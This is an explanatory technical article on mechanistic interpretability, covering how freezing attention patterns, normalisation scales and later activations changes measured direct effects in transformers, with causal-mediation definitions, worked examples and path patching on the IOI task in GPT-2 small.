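# Freezing attention patterns, LayerNorm scales and downstream activations when measuring direct effects in transformers

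## Direct effects in a transformer and what can be held fixed

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts of such a network produce those scores. One of its basic measurements is a part's direct effect, which is the change in the output when a researcher alters that part and holds chosen later computations at previously recorded values, so that the change cannot travel through them. Direct effects help separate the parts that contribute directly to the output from those that only pass information to other parts. Their size depends on which computations the researcher holds fixed, and published studies differ in this choice.

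### The forward pass

The model turns each token into a vector and then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

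A layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs separately. At each position a head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ from the stream. To decide how much position $t$ reads from an earlier position $s$, it takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $s$, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one:

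$$S_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{e^{S_{ts}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{S_{tr}}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, v_s$$

The weights $A$ are the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues stress that the pattern (where a head reads) is separable from the values (what it copies from there). An earlier component can therefore influence a later head through that head's queries, keys or values, but only changes to the queries and keys alter the pattern.

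The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream.

Neither part reads the raw stream. In the pre-norm design, which GPT-2 and Llama 3 both use, each part normalises its input first and writes its output back without normalising it. *Peri-LN* (2025) contrasts this with the original post-norm design, which normalises the sum of the stream and the new output, and so rescales the stream itself at every step. One pre-norm block is then

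$$x' = x + \sum_{h} h(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x'))$$

Two versions of Norm are common. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, set them side by side. For a vector with $d$ entries, learned gains $g$ and, in LayerNorm only, learned biases $b$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}\, g_i + b_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2}$$

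$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide a vector by the same number when its mean is zero. For example, both divide (3, 1, −1, −3) by about 2.24. If we add 4 to every entry, LayerNorm still divides by about 2.24 because it subtracts the mean first, but RMSNorm divides by about 4.58. Doubling every entry doesn't change the output of either one.

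The divisor, $\sigma$ or RMS, is the normalisation scale. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gains and adding the biases are fixed operations, which a researcher can fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. The scale cannot be folded in this way because it depends on the whole vector. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm always lies on one ellipsoid, whose shape depends only on the gains. A component that makes the stream longer therefore shrinks what every other component contributes after normalisation, even if its own output is unrelated to theirs.

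After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more, with the final scale, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the logits.

### Why the final position is special

The logits for the next token are computed from the residual stream at the last position only. Normalisation, MLPs and the unembedding act within a position, and only attention moves information between positions. Anything a component writes at an earlier position must therefore pass through at least one later attention head to influence the prediction. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Hydra Effect* that, with every other unit held constant, only units at the final position can have a direct effect, so a component at an earlier position has a direct effect of exactly zero even if the model needs it to produce the answer.

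### The indirect object identification task

Many of the experiments on this subject use the same small test. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, completes prompts like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, appears twice. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

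Their main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, since other words can also follow "to". The logit difference excludes those words, and anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out.

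In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, name mover heads act at the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy the name towards the output. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Both kinds of head are part of the circuit, but only the name movers can write to the logits without another head in between, because they act at the final position.

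### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers study what a component does by replacing its output and observing how the prediction changes. This is called ablation, and three replacements are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes only what varies across the set. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, so that the average preserved the grammar at each position but not the information about which name was duplicated. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on a different prompt. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements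 from 15 alternative prompts for each case, because results varied a good deal from one replacement to another.

Resample ablation is one direction of a wider method, activation patching. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher picks two similar prompts that call for different answers, runs the model on one and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt, overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and records how much the output changes. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the activation was necessary for the behaviour. The reverse ("denoising") tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each suffice for the answer, noising either alone does nothing, while denoising either restores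 the answer.

In ordinary patching, everything after the altered component runs as usual on the altered input. A researcher can choose independently what to put in the component's place and which later computations to recompute.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for the second setting comes from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect includes the effect of the extra aspirin. Its direct effect is the effect it has when aspirin intake stays the same, and its indirect effect is the effect it has through the aspirin, which is called a mediator.

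An attention head H in a transformer can affect the logits directly, along the residual stream, or indirectly, through later heads and MLPs. The total effect of ablating H includes the changes along all of these paths. To measure only the direct effect, the researcher ablates H and freezes the later components at their values from a reference run, usually the unmodified forward pass. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves H unablated and gives the later components the values they would have had under the ablation.

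Suppose the final scale is held fixed and H adds 2.0 to the logit difference. A later MLP reads H's output and cancels 0.5 of it (erasure), and a later head that normally adds nothing contributes 0.7 when H is ablated (self-repair). If the MLP and the later head are recomputed after H is ablated, the logit difference falls by 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. If they are frozen, it falls by the full 2.0.

Here the direct effect (−2.0) and the indirect effect (+1.2) add up to the total effect (−0.8) because the contributions are additive. Pearl shows that the two effects add up to the total in linear systems but may not in nonlinear ones, such as transformers. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 and found that the sum was still a fair approximation of the total, which they called surprising.

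In a nonlinear system, the direct effect also depends on the value at which the mediator is frozen. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it does if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, the same upstream change can have different effects depending on whether the frozen attention pattern comes from a clean run or a corrupted one. The experiment is possible in a neural network because a researcher can run the same prompt as often as necessary, whereas a doctor cannot observe one patient both treated and untreated.

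### What a researcher can freeze

Between an altered component and the logits there are five kinds of quantity to hold fixed.

- **The final scale.** Freezing it closes the route by which a longer or shorter final stream rescales every component's contribution to the logits.
- **Internal scales.** Freezing the scales in front of later heads and MLPs closes the route by which a change in the stream's length alters how strongly those components receive everything else.
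- **Attention patterns.** Freezing them closes the route through queries and keys, so that the change cannot alter where later heads read, though it can still alter the values they copy.
- **Head outputs.** Freezing them closes every route through later attention, patterns and values alike, and with it all movement between positions.
- **MLP outputs.** Freezing them closes every route through the later MLPs.

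These kinds of freezing overlap. If the outputs of all later heads are frozen, there is no need to freeze their attention patterns. If the later MLP outputs are frozen too, the internal LayerNorm scales don't matter, because the components that read through them have fixed outputs. The component can then affect the logits only through its direct path and the final LayerNorm scale. Freezing that scale as well makes the effect linear in what the component writes.

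Freezing only the attention patterns is a much weaker constraint than freezing all later head outputs. Elhage and colleagues used it early on, saving all attention patterns in one run and forcing them in later runs, to isolate the chains in which one head copies what another head has copied. With only the patterns frozen, the duplicate token heads of the IOI circuit could still affect the logits from an earlier position through the values of later heads, a path that freezing all later head outputs would block.

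Freezing attention patterns blocks more of the effect for some interventions than for others. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that 0.90 of the effect of swapping a whole hidden state remains when the attention weights are frozen. For swaps along a learned direction, the part of the effect that does not follow the intended route passes largely through the attention weights at the position where the model produces its answer.

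"Freezing LayerNorm" can mean more than one thing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) distinguishes a scale freeze, which fixes the divisor in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 small, from a full freeze, which also fixes the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. Before either experiment, putting the recorded values back into an otherwise unchanged run reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. The same test is an easy way to check any freezing code.

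### One name for several measurements

Researchers differ on which of these quantities to freeze when measuring a direct effect, and even on what to alter. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restored single hidden states to see which brought the fact back. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, wanted to know which attention heads must keep full attention when a model handles long texts, and which can switch to linear attention, an approximation that needs less computation. Their terms compare with those of the studies already described as follows.

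| Work | What the researcher alters | What stays at recorded values | Name for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | one layer's output | all other units and the final scale | direct effect |
| Wang and colleagues | one head's output | all other heads' outputs; MLPs and LayerNorms recomputed | direct effect |
| Vig and colleagues | a word in the prompt | one neuron, or one head's attention weights | direct effect |
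| Meng and colleagues | one hidden state, restored in a corrupted run | nothing after that state | indirect effect |
| Tan and colleagues | one head's output | "all other components" | direct effect |

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as the cause. For Vig and colleagues, the cause is the input text and the neuron or head is the mediator, so the direct effect is the part of the text's effect that doesn't pass through that component. Meng and colleagues use the same scheme, so they call the influence of a restored state indirect. McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause and everything downstream of it as mediators. By their definitions, Meng and colleagues' restoration experiment measures a total effect.

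Tan and colleagues use the term "direct effect" for activation patching. They describe all other components as being at their clean values, which, taken literally, would require freezing everything downstream. Standard activation patching recomputes downstream activations, so a reader cannot tell from the wording alone which effect they measured.

The first two rows are the easiest to confuse because both start from the component and exclude later attention heads. They differ in how they treat the MLPs and the final scale. In the invented example above, the rule of McGrath and colleagues gives −2.0 for head H. The rule of Wang and colleagues would let the MLP respond, so its cancellation of 0.5 would disappear along with H, giving −1.5 before any change in the final scale.

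## What the algebra says about freezing and recomputing

The −1.5 for head H leaves out the change in the final LayerNorm scale. That change has an exact formula, as does the change in a later head's output when its attention pattern and values both change.

### The final scale

At the last position, the final residual stream $r$ is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLPs there, $r = \sum_i c_i$. Let $u$ be the direction in which the unembedding reads the quantity of interest, with the normalisation gains folded in. For a single logit, $u$ is one column of $W_U$. For a logit difference it is one column minus another. With RMSNorm,

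$$\text{logit} = \frac{u \cdot r}{S} = \sum_i \frac{u \cdot c_i}{S}, \qquad S = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The terms all share $S$, which depends on every component. With $S$ fixed at its recorded value, each term depends on only one component, so replacing $c_i$ with $c_i'$ changes the logit by $u \cdot (c_i' - c_i)/S$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. McGrath and colleagues use this to show that setting a layer's output to zero and freezing everything else changes the logit by the negative of the layer's direct logit attribution, which is its output read through the unembedding at the recorded scale.

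LayerNorm behaves the same way. Subtracting the mean is linear, so we can apply it to each $c_i$ separately, and the learned bias adds a constant that no component affects.

Now let the scale respond. Suppose an intervention changes the stream from $r$ to $r + \Delta$ and the scale from $S$ to $S'$. Write $D = u \cdot \Delta / S$ for the change in the logit with the scale frozen. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \frac{u \cdot (r + \Delta)}{S'} - \frac{u \cdot r}{S} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + D) - \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

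Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive this formula for a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the head. The formula also holds when later components respond, as long as $D$ includes their changes.

The term $(S/S' - 1) \times \text{logit}$ rescales the whole logit, including the contributions of all the other components, so it can matter even when the scale barely changes. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and two tokens whose logits differ by 10, where rescaling alone widens the gap by 0.2. That would almost exactly offset the removal of a head that had contributed 0.2 to the gap.

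Recomputing the final scale gives a logit of $(S/S') \times (\text{logit} + D)$ after the intervention, which is the frozen-scale result times a factor that is the same for every token. If there is no learned bias, recomputing can therefore make the output distribution sharper or flatter, but it can't change which token has the highest logit.

Recomputing the scale instead of freezing it can change the sign of a component's measured effect. For example, in two dimensions, let the rest of the stream be (3, 1), the component (1, 3) and the readout $u$ = (1, 0). The full stream is (4, 4), its scale is 4, and the logit is 4/4 = 1. Removing the component leaves (3, 1).

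- With the scale frozen at 4, the logit falls to 3/4 = 0.75.
- With the scale recomputed, it drops to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the logit rises to 3/2.24 = 1.34.

The formula gives the same answer. The ratio $S/S'$ is 1.79, so the change is 0.79 × 1 + 1.79 × (−0.25) = 0.34. Removing the component therefore lowers the logit by 0.25 if the scale is frozen but raises it by 0.34 if the scale is recomputed. The signs differ because the component wrote mostly in a direction that does not affect the readout, so removing it cuts $u \cdot r$ by 25% but the scale by 44%. Whenever the logit is positive and the scale falls by a larger fraction than $u \cdot r$, the recomputed logit goes up.

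Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The frozen figure is the component's share of the logit the model produced. The recomputed figure compares that logit with the one the model would produce if the component wrote nothing and every other component's output stayed the same.

Whether the scale rises or falls depends on lengths and angles. If $q$ is the rest of the stream and $c$ the component, then

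$$\lVert q + c \rVert^2 - \lVert q \rVert^2 = \lVert c \rVert^2 + 2\, q \cdot c$$

Zero ablation therefore lowers the scale unless $c$ points fairly strongly against the rest of the stream. In the example, the squared length falls by 10 + 12 = 22, from 32 to 10. Resample ablation replaces $c$ with another vector. If the two vectors have the same length, the $\lVert c \rVert^2$ term cancels and only the difference in their alignment with $q$ remains, so the scale usually changes less. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head's output tends to align with the rest of the stream, while a replacement from an unrelated text doesn't. This would explain why the scale mostly fell in their resample ablations too.

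### The derivative of the normalised stream

Gradient methods estimate effects from derivatives, and freezing the scale changes the derivative. The gradient of $S$ with respect to $r$ is $S\,r/\lVert r \rVert^2$, so the product rule gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\left(\frac{r}{S}\right) = \frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{r r^\top}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\right)}_{\text{scale recomputed}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\, I}_{\text{scale frozen}}$$

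Gains multiply both from the left. For LayerNorm, $r$ becomes the centred stream, and $I$ becomes the matrix that subtracts the mean.

The bracket removes the part of a change that points along $r$. Lengthening the whole stream doesn't change the normalised output, so the derivative in that direction is zero. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) identifies this zero derivative as a source of error in attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of what replacing an activation would do. The frozen derivative keeps the part along $r$, so it predicts that a stream 10% longer gives logits 10% larger. This is correct when the scale is frozen, but in the unmodified model the logits wouldn't change.

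For a small change $\Delta$, the two predictions differ by

$$\text{logit} \times \frac{r \cdot \Delta}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The fraction is the relative growth in the residual stream's length. Freezing and recomputing the LayerNorm scale give the same estimate for a change at right angles to the stream. The estimates differ most for components that write in the stream's direction when the logit is already large.

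In the two-dimensional case, removing the component means $\Delta$ = (−1, −3). The frozen derivative predicts a change of −0.25, which matches the frozen effect exactly because the frozen map is linear. The full derivative predicts +0.25, while the true change after recomputing is +0.34. This prediction has the right sign but is too small, because removing a third or more of a stream is not a small change.

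### Pattern and values in an attention head

A head multiplies its attention pattern by its values, and an upstream change can alter both. If the pattern goes from $A$ to $A + \Delta A$ and the values from $v$ to $v + \Delta v$, the change in the weighted sum splits into three terms:

$$\Delta\Big(\sum_s A_s v_s\Big) = \underbrace{\sum_s A_s\, \Delta v_s}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \Delta A_s\, v_s}_{\text{pattern}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \Delta A_s\, \Delta v_s}_{\text{interaction}}$$

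The output matrix $W_O$ is linear, so the same split holds for what the head adds to the stream.

Suppose a head reads two positions. Its pattern changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), and its values change from (2, 0) to (4, 0). Its output under each combination of pattern and values is as follows.

| | Old values (2, 0) | New values (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Old pattern (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| New pattern (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 | 3.2 |

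The total change is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2. The value term is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, the pattern term is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the interaction term is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The interaction term is nonzero because the head's attention shifted towards the position whose value grew.

Freezing the attention pattern at its old weights leaves only the value term, 1.0. Freezing it at the new weights gives 1.6 for the same change in values, because the effect then includes the interaction term. A researcher who reports "the effect with attention frozen" could mean either number unless they state which run the pattern came from.

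Attention weights sum to one before and after the change, so the entries of $\Delta A$ sum to zero. Moving attention between positions with the same value therefore has no effect, and the pattern term depends only on how the values differ. If every value changes by the same amount, the interaction term is zero.

The interaction term also shrinks faster than the other terms. If the pattern and the values move only half as far, the value and pattern terms halve to 0.5 and 0.3, but the interaction falls to a quarter of its size, 0.15. A gradient taken at the old run captures the value and pattern terms but misses the interaction, and freezing the pattern leaves only the value term.

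### Why the reference run matters

Causal inference has separate names for these choices. In the notation of Pearl, a cause moves from a reference level $x^*$ to a new level $x$, $Z_x$ is the value that the mediator takes under $x$, and $Y_{x,z}$ is the outcome when the cause is $x$ and someone holds the mediator at $z$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y_x - Y_{x^*} \\
\text{controlled direct effect at } z &= Y_{x,z} - Y_{x^*,z} \\
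\text{natural direct effect} &= Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*} \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}
\end{aligned}$$

The natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value it had before the cause changed, while the controlled direct effect holds it at any value the experimenter chooses. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland defined the natural version in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl later renamed it.

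In the attention example, if the values are the direct route and the pattern is the mediator, the natural direct effect is 1.0 and the natural indirect effect is 0.6. The controlled direct effect is 1.0 at the old pattern and 1.6 at the new one. It would be 2.0 if the researcher forced all attention onto the first position, and 0 if onto the second.

Freezing each prompt's mediators at that prompt's own clean values gives a natural direct effect, while imposing one attention pattern or one average scale on every prompt gives a controlled direct effect. Pearl shows that in simple models, the average natural direct effect is a weighted average of controlled direct effects, where each mediator value is weighted by how often it occurs under the reference condition.

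The natural direct and indirect effects here add up to 1.6, although the total is 2.2. The missing 0.6 is the interaction. Pearl proves an identity that does hold in nonlinear systems, in which one of the two effects runs in reverse:

$$\text{TE}(x^* \to x) = \text{NDE}(x^* \to x) - \text{NIE}(x \to x^*)$$

The reverse indirect effect is the change in output when we start from the new run, keep its values and restore the old pattern. The output falls from 3.2 to 2.0, so this effect is −1.2. Subtracting it from the direct effect gives the total effect, 1.0 − (−1.2) = 2.2. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so adding the direct and ordinary indirect effects also gives the total. That sum fails when the effect of one route depends on the state of the other.

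This is a problem when an indirect effect is computed by subtracting the direct effect from the total. With the old pattern frozen, the remainder is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2, which includes the interaction. With the new pattern frozen, it is 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6, because the interaction is counted in the direct effect.

The choice of reference run matters more when the researcher freezes less of the network. If all later components and the final scale $S$ stay fixed, a change $\Delta$ has the effect $u \cdot \Delta / S$. Using another reference run can only alter $S$, which multiplies the effects of all components at that position by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. If later MLPs recompute, the reference run also determines where on their nonlinear curves they start. If only attention patterns stay fixed, it determines which positions pass the change on.

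### Effects along a chosen path

Freezing whole components can't isolate every route. Suppose head H influences a later head K, and K influences both an MLP and the logits. Measuring only the route from H through K and the MLP to the logits requires passing K's altered output to the MLP while keeping K's original output in the final sum. Freezing K would block this route, but letting K change everywhere would also include its direct effect on the logits.

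Pearl solves this by fixing the inputs to each function instead of fixing variables. On the selected edges a function receives the altered value, and on all others it receives the reference value. In Pearl's example, $X$ affects $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ affects $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$. The effect along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ comes from

$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z, x^*), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*, w)$$

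where $z^* = f_Z(x^*)$. The variable $Z$ has its new value when $W$ reads it and its old value when $Y$ does. Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that in most settings such a variable makes the average natural effects impossible to identify.

That obstacle disappears in a transformer because a researcher can run K twice and send each result along the appropriate path. Path patching automates this routing. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) shows that its output equals Pearl's path-specific effect for a deterministic model.

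Each path's effect describes a change along that path while the other paths stay at the reference, so none of these effects includes the interactions between paths. The effects therefore may not add up to the total effect, even if we can compute every one of them.

### Interaction inside activation patching

Ordinary activation patching freezes nothing downstream, but it has a reference run too: the prompt on which the researcher runs the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what follows from this. Like Vig and colleagues, they treat the prompt as the cause and the patched component $M$ as the mediator. Everything that travels around the component, along the residual stream or through other heads in its layer, is the bypass. With a clean prompt $a$ and a corrupted prompt $a'$,

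$$\begin{aligned}
\text{denoising effect} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \\
\text{noising effect} &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \\
\text{interaction} &= \text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect}
\end{aligned}$$

If the old run in the attention table is the corrupted one and the attention pattern is the component, denoising gives 0.6 and noising gives 1.2.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. Under Pearl's definition, however, denoising measures the natural indirect effect of going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Noising measures the natural indirect effect of going from clean to corrupted, with its sign reversed.

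They also derive the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the differences between the two prompts in the component's output and in the bypass. Then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if their effects on the output simply add, as they do when the rest of the network is linear over that region. Freezing everything after the component at the values of a single run would make it linear, but would also exclude the downstream responses that the interaction reflects.

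Vaidyanathan and colleagues test this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair uses the same template with three different names, so no name repeats. Besides name movers and duplicate token heads, the circuit has induction heads and S-inhibition heads. The induction heads also help detect the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads use that information to suppress the subject's name. The effects below are measured in logit difference, and 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

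| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads. Its clean output raises the logit difference by about 2.6 in a corrupted run, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowers the difference by only about 0.3, because other heads in that run perform the same function. The effect of head 9.6 changes sign between the two measures, and its rank drops from 2nd to 142nd. By contrast, the induction and duplicate token heads' signal about a repeated name has almost no effect when the rest of the model processes a prompt without the repetition, but it matters a good deal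 in the clean run. Over all heads, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.51.

The effects behind these averages vary widely across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the mean. The design also can't show where an interaction arises, because all downstream computation runs freely in all four passes. The −2.281 for head 9.9 therefore mixes the responses of later heads, MLPs and normalisation scales, and separating them requires freezing.

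Using denoising throughout leaves out the interaction, which solves only part of the problem. It recovers the backup name movers, eight heads whose importance shows mainly when the name movers are missing, and ranks seven of them in the top 26. But the three duplicate token heads, which the circuit needs, fall to ranks 63, 129 and 139.

Closer prompts also reduce the interaction, because they make $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ smaller. The rank correlation between noising and denoising rose to 0.92 when the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the two names, and it was 0.99 on a subject-verb agreement task where one word changes from singular to plural. Vig and colleagues found direct and indirect effects that nearly added up, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain by the small differences between the prompts used. However, a prompt with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so the comparison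 no longer tests the heads that detect repetition, which is partly why the interaction is small.

A third option is to patch components together. The effect of noising two components $A$ and $B$ together is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross-interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each partly compensates when the other is ablated.

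But testing pairs of heads isn't enough. The backup head 11.2 has a cross-interaction of only 0.008 with head 9.9, but 0.596 with the three name movers jointly. Even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets, so testing every set is infeasible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove it. Measuring it for one component takes four forward passes per pair of prompts, and the two unpatched passes can be reused for all components.

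### Four definitions in one notation

Researchers use "direct effect" for several of these quantities, and a small extension of the two-dimensional example distinguishes them. Let the final stream be $r = e + h + k + m$, where $h$ is the output of head H, $k$ and $m$ are the outputs of later heads and later MLPs, and $e$ is everything that H can't affect. Let $h'$ be the altered output of H, let $m'$ be the output of the later MLPs when they read $h'$ and $k$ stays fixed, and let $S(\cdot)$ be the scale of a stream.

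As before, H writes (1, 3), the rest of the stream is (3, 1), the readout is (1, 0) and the logit is 1. The rest now includes an MLP that writes (−0.5, −1) in response to H and nothing without it. There is also a later head that writes nothing while H is active and (0.5, 0) when H is gone. Neither reads the other. Removing H then has these effects:

| What the researcher recomputes | Logit after the change | Effect in the example | Work |
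|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $\dfrac{u \cdot (e + h' + k + m)}{S(r)}$ | −0.25 | McGrath and colleagues; Rushing and Nanda |
| the final scale | $\dfrac{u \cdot (e + h' + k + m)}{S(e + h' + k + m)}$ | +0.34 | Baroni and colleagues |
| later MLPs and all scales, with other heads frozen | $\dfrac{u \cdot (e + h' + k + m')}{S(e + h' + k + m')}$ | +0.23 | Wang and colleagues |
| what follows from one changed edge, here H → MLP | $\dfrac{u \cdot (e + h + k + m')}{S(e + h + k + m')}$ | −0.05 | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |

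The total effect, with the later head responding as well, is +0.26.

The single-edge effect is direct only with respect to the component at the other end of the edge. For the edge from H to the MLP, it measures what happens when H is removed from the MLP's input only, while H's own contribution to the final stream stays in place. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this a path-specific effect, and they count each normalisation as part of the component whose input it normalises. Under that convention, the effect for an edge straight from H to the output is the same as the effect with only the final scale recomputed. Freezing the final scale at 4 would change the H → MLP effect from −0.05 to +0.125.

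Because researchers disagree about the final scale, they also describe the same discrepancy differently. Baroni and colleagues define the direct effect with the scale recomputed, so they treat direct logit attribution as an approximation, whose error in GPT-2 small averages about half the size of the effect. Rushing and Nanda define the direct effect at the original scale, so they count the change in scale as a form of self-repair.

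## Path patching: which later components are frozen

Path patching changes what one component sends to chosen receivers and holds other components at their recorded outputs. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. Later researchers used the same name for methods that freeze different parts of the model, so a head with a large direct effect under one version can have almost none under another.

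### The four forward passes

The method needs two prompts. The original is an IOI sentence, like the one about Mary and John. The new prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The researcher picks one attention head as the sender, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record all activations.
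2. Run it on the original prompt and record all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from step 1. Freeze every other head at its output from step 2, and recompute the MLPs and LayerNorms. Record what each receiver would get.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender back at its normal output. Overwrite only the receivers, using the values from step 3, and let everything after them run as usual.

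The score is the change in logit difference between steps 2 and 4, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Step 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head, and step 4 measures how much the remaining influence affects the prediction. For a receiver in the middle of the network, the score therefore combines the sender's effect on the receiver, with the heads between them frozen, and the receiver's effect on the logits, with nothing after it frozen. If the receiver is the final residual stream, only the last LayerNorm and the unembedding follow it, so step 4 gives the same logits as step 3.

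Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the receiver. Patching the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) raised it. Negative name movers lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. The researchers then used the name movers' queries as receivers and found the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Two more rounds found the duplicate token and induction heads, and then heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token. When the researchers mean-ablated all heads outside the resulting circuit of 26, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

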